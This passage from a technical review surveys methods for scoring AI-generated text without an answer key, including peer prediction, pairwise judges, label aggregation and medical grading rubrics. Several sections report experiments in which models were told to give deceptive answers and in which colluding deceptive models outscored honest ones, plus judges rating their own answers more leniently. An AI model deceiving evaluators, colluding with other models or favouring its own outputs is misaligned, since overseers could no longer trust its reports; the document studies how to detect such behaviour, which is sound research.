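Qiu and colleagues also told some models to give false but convincing answers, and tested whether the scores could distinguish these from honest ones. Judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the size gap was more than 100 times. They explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who is less able to work out the answer alone relies more on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a dishonest one does more damage.

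The results were less reliable for individual questions. Across 36 pairings of predictors and answering models, the honest answer scored higher than the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. The best pairing had a predictor larger than the models it was evaluating, so a wide gap in size isn't the only factor.

Scores also correlated only weakly with whether individual answers were correct. The correlation was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one, so the larger predictor tended to score wrong answers higher. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues reply that correlations with a right-or-wrong label are always low, even for a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. This overstates the problem, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would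 have a correlation of about 0.8. Nor would it explain the negative correlation.

Qiu and colleagues prefer to compare average scores with average accuracy by domain, which gives an overall correlation of 0.50. The correlation was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The humanities are probably the closest of these domains to essay writing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method works better in science because the models' priors differ less there.

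### Free text with one correct answer

If a question has one correct answer, an evaluator can try to reconstruct it from the experts' answers. *Quality Control for Crowd Workers and for Language Models* describes AQER, which does this for short factual answers. AQER converts every answer into an embedding and averages the embeddings to create a synthetic model answer. It then gives more weight to experts whose answers are usually close to the average, and repeats the calculation until the weights stop changing.

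Averaging works because independent mistakes point in different directions and cancel out. If M answers have an average similarity S to the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity of their average to the correct answer is about:

S / √(S² + (1 − S²)/M)

With S = 0.5, averaging 10 answers raises the similarity to 0.88, and averaging 40 raises it to 0.96. If all the answers contain the same mistake, the similarity stays at 0.5.

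AQER's scores for workers correlated with expert grades at 0.950 and 0.915 on two sets of 15 questions, each answered by 40 people. A language model judge reached 0.888 and 0.793. On a third set, built from computer science coursework, AQER reached 0.964 and the judge 0.960. The researchers created the 20 artificial workers in that set by sorting real students' answers by grade and giving each worker answers of similar quality, which makes good and bad workers easier to tell apart. All these correlations use workers' averages over many questions, so they should be higher than GEM's correlations for single reviews.

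Reweighting can recover the correct answer to a question that most workers get wrong in the same way, provided the minority does better on other questions. AQER could eventually fail in simulations with increasingly correlated answers and other difficulties.

Essay scoring is explicitly outside the method's scope. If half a class argues for compulsory voting and half against, the average embedding lies between the two positions, and an essay that avoids taking a side might be closest to it.

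### When an informative answer is not a good one

Lu and colleagues assume that better and more insightful reports will agree more closely. The assumption is plausible for restaurant reviews, where careful customers notice the same slow service, but it fails when experts share a misconception.

Lu and colleagues mention the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is the state's most famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose the predictor gives a peer a 50% chance of saying yes, which rises to 80% if another person says yes and falls to 20% if that person says no. When the peer says yes, the other person's answer scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if it was yes, which is wrong, and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92 if it was no, which is right.

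Qiu and colleagues argue that a well-informed expert can help predict the answers of less informed ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. But a correct answer helps only if the predictor can infer the common mistake from it, and the studies of correlated errors found that language models often share mistakes.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 60% of people say yes to the Philadelphia question, but the average prediction was 75%. "No" then earns the higher score, because 40% chose it and only 25% were expected to. Answering honestly maximises a person's expected score, even if they think they are in the minority. However, the method requires everyone to forecast how others will answer, which Lu and colleagues consider impractical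 for text.

Experts can also collude. In the example from Miller and colleagues, buyers could all agree to report being pleased whatever they thought. Each would then score ln 0.71 = −0.34, better than the average of −0.63 when everyone is honest, and none could gain by breaking the agreement. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of peer prediction, since honesty is only one of many equilibria and experts can score at least as well in uninformative ones.

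Subtracting the second term of the score solves this problem if the predictor accounts for the agreement. It would then assign a probability of 1 to a "pleased" report in advance, and every score would be 0. The theorem by Qiu and colleagues relies on predictors that adjust in this way, but a real language model may not. In one of their tests with four models and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, two deceptive models were enough for deceptive answers to score higher than honest ones. With a much smaller predictor, a model still generally scored higher by answering honestly, even when the other three were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues regard collusion as an unsolved problem.

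They reject the broader objection that their method just rewards similarity to an honest majority. Small predictors still resisted deception better than large ones in further tests with models from different families and with pools split equally between honest and deceptive models.

This scoring is harder to defend for original work. Suppose one reviewer finds a fatal error in a proof and no other reviewer notices it. Reporting the error doesn't help predict the other reviews, so it scores about 0, while a list of routine complaints scores higher.

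Robertson's method avoids this because it doesn't use peers. It compares a model's answer with repeated answers to the same task and with answers to other tasks, and estimates how much the answer reveals about the task. In the coin example, each report carries 0.37 nats of information about the coin, although the two reports share only 0.22. An original criticism would raise the score if the model would repeat it for this paper but not for others. But so would any text that identifies the paper, and a model that just copied out the question would get the highest possible score. The method also needs a rule for which answers count as the same, which is hard to write for essays.

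Rewriting answers to keep style from affecting their scores can also remove evidence of their quality. GEM prompts GPT-4o to rewrite reviews without specific details about the paper's methods and findings. A review that shows exactly where a proof fails and one that vaguely doubts it could therefore both become "The reviewer criticizes the proof" and get the same score.

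## Judges that turn texts into labels

A grader who reads two reviews of the same proof can say which is better, even if a scoring program can't tell them apart. If the grader must answer A, B or tie, those answers are labels, so Corrada-Emmanuel's logic applies to the grader, though still not to the people who wrote the reviews.

Using a judge to compare two essays solves three of the four problems that essays cause for label-based methods. A program can tell whether two verdicts are the same, each verdict is either right or wrong, and at most one of the three possible verdicts can be right. The fourth problem remains, because there may be no right verdict when two essays are good in different ways.

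A verdict also leaves out most of what the grader noticed. "A" could mean that the first essay is brilliant or only that it is less bad than the second. The number of comparisons grows quickly too, from 45 pairs for 10 essays to 4,950 for 100. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) mentions this growth as a drawback. Scoring each of the 100 essays separately takes only 100 gradings, but separate scores can miss small differences and are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts if the evaluator switches to another judge model.

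A label also doesn't show what the grader took "better" to mean. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) studies instructions with more than one reasonable reading. If an instruction says to mark toxic comments but doesn't mention sarcasm, readers will disagree about whether to mark "That was a brilliant move, genius." Suppose 20% of comments are like this, and one reading counts them all as toxic while the other counts none. Any label on one of these comments is wrong under one of the readings, so any way of labelling them is wrong on at least 10% of all comments under at least one reading. More labels from the same judge don't help, because the judge would give the same labels whichever reading the instruction's author intended. Rewording the instruction might help. In a test on a small Qwen model, Anahtarci could prove that some error was unavoidable for one wording but could not prove it for a paraphrase.

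### Who judges the judge

If we appoint a judge because we don't trust an expert, we may not trust the judge either. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this an infinite monitoring chain, but argues that each monitor has a simpler task than the one before, until someone only has to count verdicts.

The reply is right that verdicts can be counted, but the counts don't show whether a particular verdict was correct. To find that out, someone still has to read both essays and know as much as a good judge does. At most, the counts can trigger an alarm like the one tested on the 25 MT-Bench comparisons. If the judges agree on everything, another reader has to check their verdicts.

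### From comparisons to a quality scale

An evaluator with many pairwise verdicts usually wants a ranking. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each output a strength and assumes that:

probability that X beats Y = strength of X / (strength of X + strength of Y)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. Here are two invented sets of results for three essays, with 30 comparisons for each pair and no ties.

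| | Ordinary results | Cyclic results |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X wins 20 | X wins 20 |
| Y against Z | Y wins 20 | Y wins 20 |
| X against Z | X wins 24 | Z wins 20 |
| Best-fitting strengths of X, Y and Z | 4, 2 and 1 | 1, 1 and 1 |

Strengths of 4 for X, 2 for Y and 1 for Z fit the ordinary results perfectly. They predict that X beats Y two thirds of the time and beats Z 80% of the time. Multiplying all three strengths by ten would change none of these predictions. The strengths therefore measure only how the essays compare with one another, so three terrible essays could get the same strengths as three excellent ones.

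In the cyclic results, X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. Each essay wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts an even split for every pair. But graders preferred one essay by two to one in every pair. An evaluator who looked only at the strengths would miss this, but could find it by comparing the predictions with the results. If the model were right, a mismatch this large would occur less than once in 500 times.

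Cycles can arise even when every grader is consistent. Suppose three graders each compare every pair ten times. One always ranks the essays X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Together they produce exactly the cyclic results. The graders may value clarity, evidence and originality differently, and no single scale can represent all three rankings. But if one grader's three verdicts form a cycle and the essays do have a correct order, at least one of those verdicts must be wrong.

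### What expert comparisons cost

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test from OpenAI, shows how much expert time good comparisons can take. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, 220 of which are published. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, which includes legal documents, slide decks and spreadsheets. Each task takes such a professional seven hours on average. Others in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which.

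Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, so each model required 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, that is roughly a year of full-time work, although ranking several models' work together would take less time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so this figure is a poor guide to what they can do now.

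The professionals agreed with one another 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model to make the comparisons, and it agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. They offer it as a cheaper and faster option but not a full substitute. If each comparison has one correct verdict, these rates mean that the less accurate of two professionals is right at most 85.5% of the time, and the less accurate of a professional and the model at most 83%. These limits are too close to show how much worse the model is.

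Expert comparisons are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec*, the test of executive decisions, warns that a new group of graders would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes harder over time, because the original experts are no longer available and the whole study may have to be rerun.

### Nine judges and ten physicians

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with physicians on much shorter texts. Five language models filled in the missing part of 3,800 German medical flashcards. Ten physicians shared the marking, rating answers correct or incorrect or abstaining, and nine language models marked all the answers. The physicians could see a reference answer, so the task is closer to grading a checkable question than an essay.

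On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with their consensus with a kappa of 0.694, and the weakest with a kappa of 0.327. Physicians averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the consensus of the other nine. Combining judges into panels barely helped. The researchers tried all 64 odd-sized panels they could form from seven of the judges, and the best had a kappa only 0.001 higher than Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even that gain may be overstated, because they chose the panel on the same questions they used to measure it.

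Five of the judges had also written some of the answers. Four of them marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth was about 4 points stricter. Judges were also more generous to a related model in five of six cases. But a judge that is lenient with every model would produce the same results. The gap between a judge and those from other families would show favouritism only if it were larger for the judge's own answers than for other models' answers.

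The clearest difference between the physicians and the judges was how often they abstained. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine judges abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and two of them, including the best, never abstained on any of the 19,000 answers. If a judge guesses instead of abstaining, an evaluator who counts verdicts will count the guess the same as a confident verdict.

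### Estimating accuracy without a key

Suppose several graders have passed or failed the same essays and nobody knows the correct verdicts. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each grader's accuracy from the verdicts alone. A typical version uses the graders' votes as a first guess at the correct verdicts. It then estimates how often each grader makes each kind of mistake, re-estimates the verdicts with more weight on the better graders, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, note that this procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best one, and derive a more direct calculation.

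A simple case shows where the information comes from. Suppose each grader is equally accurate on good and bad essays. Let s be a grader's skill, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy:

s = 2 × accuracy − 1

If two graders make their mistakes independently, then:

s₁ × s₂ = 2 × agreement rate − 1

Suppose graders 1 and 2 agree on 74% of essays, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then s₁s₂ = 0.48, s₁s₃ = 0.32 and s₂s₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives s₁² = 0.64, so s₁ = 0.8 and grader 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for grader 2 and 70% for grader 3.

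Jaffe and colleagues also handle graders who are more accurate on one label than on the other. They assume that the items are a random sample, that graders' errors are independent among items with the same correct label, and that most graders do better than guessing. The last assumption again rules out the solution with right and wrong swapped.

NTQR's *Evaluating LLMs that grade other LLMs* tries this kind of estimate on the 281 arithmetic answers from PaLM 2, 237 of them incorrect. Two of the judges, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, were also in the earlier test of the alarm.

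| Judge | Accuracy on incorrect answers | Estimate | Accuracy on correct answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 9% | 8% | 86% | 85% |
| Mistral Large | 11% | 13% | 98% | 104% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89% | 93% | 48% | 50% |

The estimates are close, although they were calculated without an answer key. NTQR used the key only to choose between two possible solutions, and assuming that most of the judges beat guessing would have led to the same choice. An accuracy of 104% is impossible, which shows that the errors were not perfectly independent. A majority vote would have been far worse. According to the published counts, it would have marked only 45 of the 281 answers as incorrect and been right on 83 (30%).

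### When judges share mistakes

The assumption of independence matters even for a single vote. Three graders, each right 80% of the time, vote A, A and B, and A and B were equally likely to be correct beforehand. If the graders are independent, the probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 when A is correct and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 when B is correct. The odds are four to one, so A is 80% likely to be correct. But if the second grader copied the first, there are only two independent votes, one for each answer, and A is 50% likely to be correct.

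Copying also distorts the accuracy estimates. The two copies agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with the third grader 68% of the time. The formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 100% and the independent grader 68%, though all three are right 80% of the time. Unlike the 104%, these figures are all possible, so the evaluator cannot tell from them that the assumption has failed.

Real judges are somewhere between independent graders and copies of one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes a test in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences between their ratings and a human's had a correlation of about 0.65. This may overstate how similar the models' errors are, because an odd rating from the human would make both models look wrong in the same direction.

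Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and finds that the two agreed with each other more than with human labels. This remained true with more advanced models from each vendor. The study can't determine why. Possible causes include similar training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human graders.

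Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replace the assumption of independence with a model of how judges influence the outcome together. Let vⱼ be 1 if judge j passes an essay and 0 otherwise. For each correct label:

probability of the votes ∝ exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ)

The first sum covers the judges and the second covers pairs of judges. A high hⱼ means judge j tends to pass essays, and a positive Wⱼₖ means judges j and k tend to pass the same ones. If the W values are the same for good and bad essays, the best way to combine the votes is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between judges. If the W values differ, the pattern of agreement between judges is also evidence of whether an essay is good.

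As an extreme example, suppose every judge passes half of the good essays and half of the bad ones, so no single judge's vote helps tell them apart. But the judges tend to vote together on good essays, either all for or all against, and to split on bad ones. A method that assumes the judges are independent can't distinguish good essays from bad with any number of votes, but one that measures how lopsided the vote is, in either direction, becomes almost perfect as the panel grows.

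Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes judges are independent can do worse than one that already knows how they depend on one another, because it can treat a shared error as strong evidence. This gap can remain however many judges vote, even when each is better than chance. In practice, the dependence has to be estimated, and six judges already form 15 pairs. The new model still did better than the older methods on three real tasks with six judges.

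Judges also differ in reliability. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, addresses this for ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5. The method gives each judge a reliability α and a set of thresholds β, and assumes that:

probability of a rating of k or higher = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αθ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the unknown quality of the text. A judge whose ratings barely depend on quality has an α near zero and hardly affects the result. A lenient judge has low thresholds. On a five-point scale, the model needs five numbers per judge, whereas Dawid and Skene's method needs 20 because it ignores the order of the ratings. AGORA can therefore work with fewer texts.

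Ahn tested AGORA on 100 random panels of five judges. With 50 news summaries, its scores had a correlation of 0.545 with human ratings, compared with 0.518 for a simple average and 0.514 for Dawid and Skene's method. With all 1,600 summaries, the correlations were 0.568, 0.543 and 0.561, in the same order. AGORA also came first on chatbot dialogue and translations, but its gain over the simple average never exceeded 0.03.

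AGORA still assumes independence, and Ahn warns that it inherits any bias all the judges share. AGORA usually beat the average even in panels with two models from the same family. But shared errors affect the average too, so this doesn't show that they are harmless.

Ahn also tried keeping only which of two texts each judge had rated higher. The correlation with human ratings then fell on all three full sets, from 0.568 to 0.558 for summaries, 0.729 to 0.705 for dialogue and 0.439 to 0.363 for translations. This suggests reducing ratings to pairwise comparisons loses some useful information, although the two versions of the method also differ in other ways.

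### Unanimous and wrong

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, discuss vote entropy, which measures how evenly a panel is split. It is zero when the judges are unanimous, whether their shared verdict is right or wrong. On the five test sets in their October 2026 study, the majority verdict was wrong 19% to 37% of the time.

Their own method also changes the order of the two answers or the grading instructions, where such data exist, and checks whether the judges' verdicts change. In one example, every judge on a panel preferred the same answer, but the human label favoured the other one. The votes showed no sign of a problem, but the panel's preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

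When Ba and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong verdicts with the same votes, their method gave the wrong verdict the higher risk 69% of the time. Vote entropy is identical for both verdicts in such a pair, so it could do no better than chance. If an evaluator accepted only the half of verdicts with the lowest risk, an average of 14.7% would be wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method. The method needs the probability that a judge assigns to each verdict, which some companies don't reveal. It would also miss a shared mistake that stays the same under every change.

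### How many human labels a judge can save

Shared errors also distort models' scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this by using the best model from each company as a judge on multiple-choice questions. The judges overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also couldn't give a stronger model credit for correctly answering a question they had got wrong.

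Grading models by their agreement with a judge can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 84 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One model gets the same 84 right plus 4 more, and a better model gets the same 84 right plus 10 more. The first model disagrees with the judge 4 times and scores 96, while the better model disagrees 10 times and scores 90.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that such reversals occur whenever each question has two possible answers and all the models are right on every question the judge gets right. They also show that a judge can agree with humans often and still rank models wrongly. With 85% agreement, about the level they give for judges on MT-Bench, a model's score can be up to 15 points too high or too low. Without further assumptions, the judge can rank two models reliably only if they differ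 by more than 30 points.

An evaluator can correct the judge by having people grade a random sample of the outputs:

corrected score = judge's average on all outputs + (human average − judge's average) on the sample

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 essays. On a random sample of 200 of them, the judge passes 71% and human graders pass 61%. The judge's pass rate is 10 points too high on the sample, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 essays is 60%.

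*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of wrongly passing and wrongly failing outputs into the estimate. In a simple version, suppose a judge passes 90% of good essays, 30% of bad ones and 72% of all essays. Then 70% of the essays must be good, because 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. The method can also allow for a judge who is more accurate on some kinds of output than on others.

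The correction needs fewer human grades than a method that ignores the judge. With unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting of them, it reduces the number of human grades needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this reduction cannot exceed one half.

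Suppose a model does 90 of 100 tasks well, and a judge grades 90 of the 100 outputs correctly. The most useful judge with that accuracy would catch all 10 failures but also fail 10 good outputs, so half of its "fail" verdicts would be wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human grades, ρ², would be 0.44, so an evaluator who would otherwise need 1,000 human grades would still need about 560.

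The proof covers scores with two values, such as pass and fail, and estimates with no systematic error. It also requires the human-graded outputs to be a random sample. A judge that is much better than the model can reduce the number of human grades needed by more than half, but this was rare in tests on MMLU (a multiple-choice test) and MT-Bench. It happened only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The newest models are therefore the hardest to evaluate this way, because there may be no better model to judge them.

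Even a judge that agrees with people almost as often as they agree with one another may only slightly reduce the number of human comparisons needed. GDPval's automated grader, for example, agrees with professionals 66% of the time. As a rough illustration, assume that models win about half of their comparisons, there are no ties and the grader errs equally often in both directions. The correlation ρ between the grader's verdicts and the professionals' is then 0.32, and ρ² is about 0.10. An evaluator estimating how often professionals prefer a model's work would still need about 90% of the expert comparisons required without the grader.

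## Rubrics that split a text into many yes-or-no decisions

A rubric records more of what a judge notices than a single verdict does, because the judge answers many small questions about a text, such as whether it names the diagnosis. Each answer is a label, so even one essay produces enough labels to count.

### How a rubric produces a score

Many rubrics consist of yes-or-no criteria, each worth some number of points. Suppose someone with sudden chest pain asks a chatbot what to do, and a physician writes this rubric for the answer.

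| Criterion | Points | Does the answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call an ambulance at once | 9 | Yes |
| Warns against driving to the hospital | 5 | Yes |
| Explains that the pain may come from the heart | 4 | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | 2 | No |
| Suggests waiting an hour to see whether the pain passes | −8 | Yes |

The score is the total for the criteria the answer meets, divided by the total of the positive points:

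(9 + 5 + 4 − 8) / 20 = 50%

Without the dangerous suggestion, the same answer would score 90%.

HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, uses this formula, and many later medical tests have adopted its approach. *TheraAgent* (2026) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to HealthBench over a year. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) count about 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria in it.

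In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) required each criterion, written by clinicians, to describe one thing that an answer should or shouldn't do. No medical claim could earn points twice, and the weights reflected clinical importance and the harm an error could cause. The team also linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source, so a reader can check why an answer lost points.

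To apply a rubric, a judge reads the text and marks each criterion as met or unmet. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that has the judge assess each criterion separately, so that a good impression on one doesn't influence the others. The judge may also reply that it cannot assess a criterion. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) have the judge assess all the criteria at once but hide their weights from it.

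Weighted criteria can explain nearly all the variation in a human grader's marks. Rao and Callison-Burch used data from a university chemistry exam, which included the teaching assistants' marks but not the weights behind them. On three of the four questions, a weighted sum of the criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks. This left little room for a general impression of the answer to affect the mark, which would be unusual in essay grading.

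### Splitting a text into claims

With a rubric, a grader checks whether the text contains what the task calls for. In claim splitting, the grader instead breaks the text into individual claims and checks whether each is true, as Farquhar and colleagues did with biographies. If a grader splits a report into 20 claims and finds evidence for 18 of them, the report scores 90%.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. Its software splits the advice that physicians gave patients online into single recommendations and looks up medical evidence for each. A recommendation scores 1 if the evidence supports it, 0.5 if the evidence is neutral and 0 if the evidence contradicts it. A single contradicted recommendation excludes the whole case.

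A model then turns the remaining advice into weighted criteria for grading other answers. For example, an answer might gain points for identifying norovirus as the likely cause of an illness and lose points for suggesting antibiotics to treat a virus.

Accuracy scores and rubrics can each catch faults that the other misses. A report whose only claim is true scores 100% for accuracy, however much it leaves out. A rubric catches the omissions its authors thought of, but it can miss a false statement they didn't expect.

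Graders can also split the same text in different ways. "Sales rose 10% to $40 million" could be one claim or two. If the total is right but the growth rate is wrong, the sentence is false as one claim, but half true as two. Graders who split it differently would therefore give it different scores even if they agreed about every fact.

### Applying the label logic to criteria

Suppose two judges apply the same ten criteria to an essay. The first marks 4 as met and 6 as unmet, while the second marks 7 as met and 3 as unmet. The smaller counts, 4 and 3, add up to 70% of the ten criteria. By the bound for pairs of graders, the judges cannot both be more than 70% accurate on both labels.

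The exact limit is two thirds, because criteria come in whole numbers. If the essay really meets 6 criteria, the first judge can be right on at most 4 of those 6, and the second on at most 3 of the 4 the essay doesn't meet. With any other number, one of these shares falls below two thirds.

With pairwise verdicts, the logic could evaluate only the judges. Here it can also provide information about the essay, because the essay's unweighted score is the number of criteria whose correct label is "met". Suppose an evaluator has good reason to believe that both judges are more than 60% accurate on both labels. If the essay met five criteria or fewer, the second judge could be right on at most 60% of the unmet ones (3 of 5). If it met seven or more, the first judge could be right on at most about 57% of the met ones (4 of 7). The essay must therefore meet exactly six.

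The evaluator would need outside evidence for that belief, such as the judges' record on criteria that experts had already marked. Each criterion must also have a correct answer. "Names the diagnosis" has one, but "argues persuasively" may not, so the evaluator may still have to ask whether an answer key exists for each criterion.

### Agreement on medical criteria

Zhao and colleagues tested how well a model could apply their rubrics. Grading one language model's answers to 159 cases based on real laboratory reports required 1,296 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Three physicians who hadn't helped write the rubrics also made these decisions.

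The automated grader agreed with the majority of the three physicians with a kappa of 0.86. The physicians averaged 0.81 when each was compared with the other two and a fourth physician broke ties. The comparison is fair because both figures measure agreement with a majority of three.

Agreement was lower on criteria about applying evidence, such as whether an answer correctly used a guideline to judge a patient's risk. Individual physicians had kappas of 0.48 to 0.69 on these criteria, and the grader had 0.70. The grader did at least as well as the physicians, but it was measured against a less certain standard.

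The open-ended laboratory cases showed larger differences between models than the multiple-choice questions did. All ten models answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about guidelines correctly, but they earned only 18% to 45% of the points on the cases. The two parts of the test differed in format and scoring, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure difficulty alone.

Physicians agreed less in a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) had two physicians independently decide whether a model's answers met each criterion in 77 cases. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 decisions, with a kappa of 0.51. If each decision has one correct answer, the less accurate physician was right at most 87.8% of the time.

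The best automated grader in that study reached a kappa of 0.70 against final verdicts, which reviewers had settled after seeing where the physicians disagreed. Hisada and colleagues compared the physicians only with each other, so the grader's kappa doesn't show that it was better than a physician.

The physicians in the Japanese study graded the answers while they were still revising the rubrics. The physicians in the other study used finished criteria tied to specific sources, which may be why they agreed more. But the two studies also used different questions and answers, so we can't determine the reason by comparing them.

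### The difficulty moves into the rubric

Graders can agree almost perfectly when the criteria are specific. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on professional tasks such as preparing a financial workbook, with an average of 71 criteria per task. Each criterion states the expected value or property, so a grader can check it without redoing the work. Three human experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time on average, and a model agreed with them 96.2% of the time (kappa of 0.91).

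The sample covered only the more important criteria and left out some easy passes. More importantly, the graders could agree because an expert had already decided what a correct answer looked like, spending three to eight hours on each task to gather the files, solve the task and write the rubric.

The person who writes a rubric can be wrong. More than a third of the problems that Hisada and colleagues corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. One rubric both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medication.

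A rubric can also be right in one country and wrong in another. When a Japanese user asked for help with chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised calling 119, Japan's emergency number. The answer scored 51% on a direct translation of the original rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 84% on the version adapted for Japan.

In conversations that were identical in both versions, changing the text of a criterion reversed 17.7% of the verdicts on the same answers. Grading unchanged criteria a second time reversed 7.3%. The overall ranking of 18 models stayed much the same, so a ranking can be stable even when many verdicts on individual answers are wrong.

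Even a sound criterion may measure something the question didn't ask for. Some criteria in the test by Zhao and colleagues gave points for naming a supporting source when the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a correct answer could lose those points.

Models are much worse than people at choosing criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to judge, for example because the worse answer is longer or better formatted. Experts wrote a short rubric for each task without seeing the answers. Two people and Google's Gemini then judged 100 of the pairs, using either the experts' rubrics or ones Gemini had written.

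| Who judged the pairs | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the human-written rubrics lowered the people's scores by 31 points and Gemini's by 29. Replacing the people with Gemini lowered scores by only 7 to 9 points, so on this sample the rubric mattered more than three times as much as the grader. But the people never judged the pairs without a rubric, so their results can't show whether the human-written rubrics helped them or the replacements misled them.

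One task shows how a rubric can mislead. A user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. One answer asks for the rate, while the other assumes 3% and calculates a result. The human-written rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the generated rubric rewards the calculation.

Generating more rubrics did not help GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy fell slightly from 48.0% with 4 rubrics to 46.8% with 32. A newer Gemini model reached 75.4% with two human-written criteria and 85.3% with eight. The newest models in the study date from early 2026, so current models may write better rubrics.

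Gerek and colleagues measured how much a score depends on which rubric a model happens to write. In their method, an AI agent studies a software project and a reported problem, then writes criteria for a good fix. Another model applies these criteria to proposed fixes. The researchers had the agent write three rubrics for each of 100 tasks.

On a scale from 0 to 1, scores had a standard deviation of 0.081 between rubrics, about four times the 0.020 found when the judge applied the same rubric repeatedly. Inconsistent judging therefore accounts for only about 6% of the total variance. Grading a text many times with one rubric would barely make its score more reliable, and averaging over several rubrics should help more.

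The variation matters most for single tasks and for comparisons between texts graded with different rubrics. All three sets of rubrics distinguished working fixes from faulty ones about equally well. On average, in 82% to 84% of comparisons within a task, a fix that passed the project's tests scored higher than one that failed.

Some kinds of criteria also require more judgment than others. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade research reports on 931 criteria. The models disagreed on about 21.5% of the verdicts overall, 27.9% for criteria about critical analysis, and 14% to 15% for criteria about listing items or covering a topic in depth.

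These disagreements are between models, not experts, but they still limit accuracy. If each criterion has one correct verdict, the less accurate model was right on at most 86% of the critical-analysis criteria. Critical analysis is also a large part of what most essays should contain, so keeping only the criteria on which judges agree would risk removing it from the score.

### Meeting every criterion and still being poor

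A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) tested this by inserting errors into otherwise unchanged medical answers. Existing rubrics missed some clinically meaningful errors, especially ones nobody could have anticipated. Added criteria for particular kinds of error caught more errors but also flagged the original answers. Because the errors were artificial, the results don't show how often rubrics miss the mistakes models make on their own.

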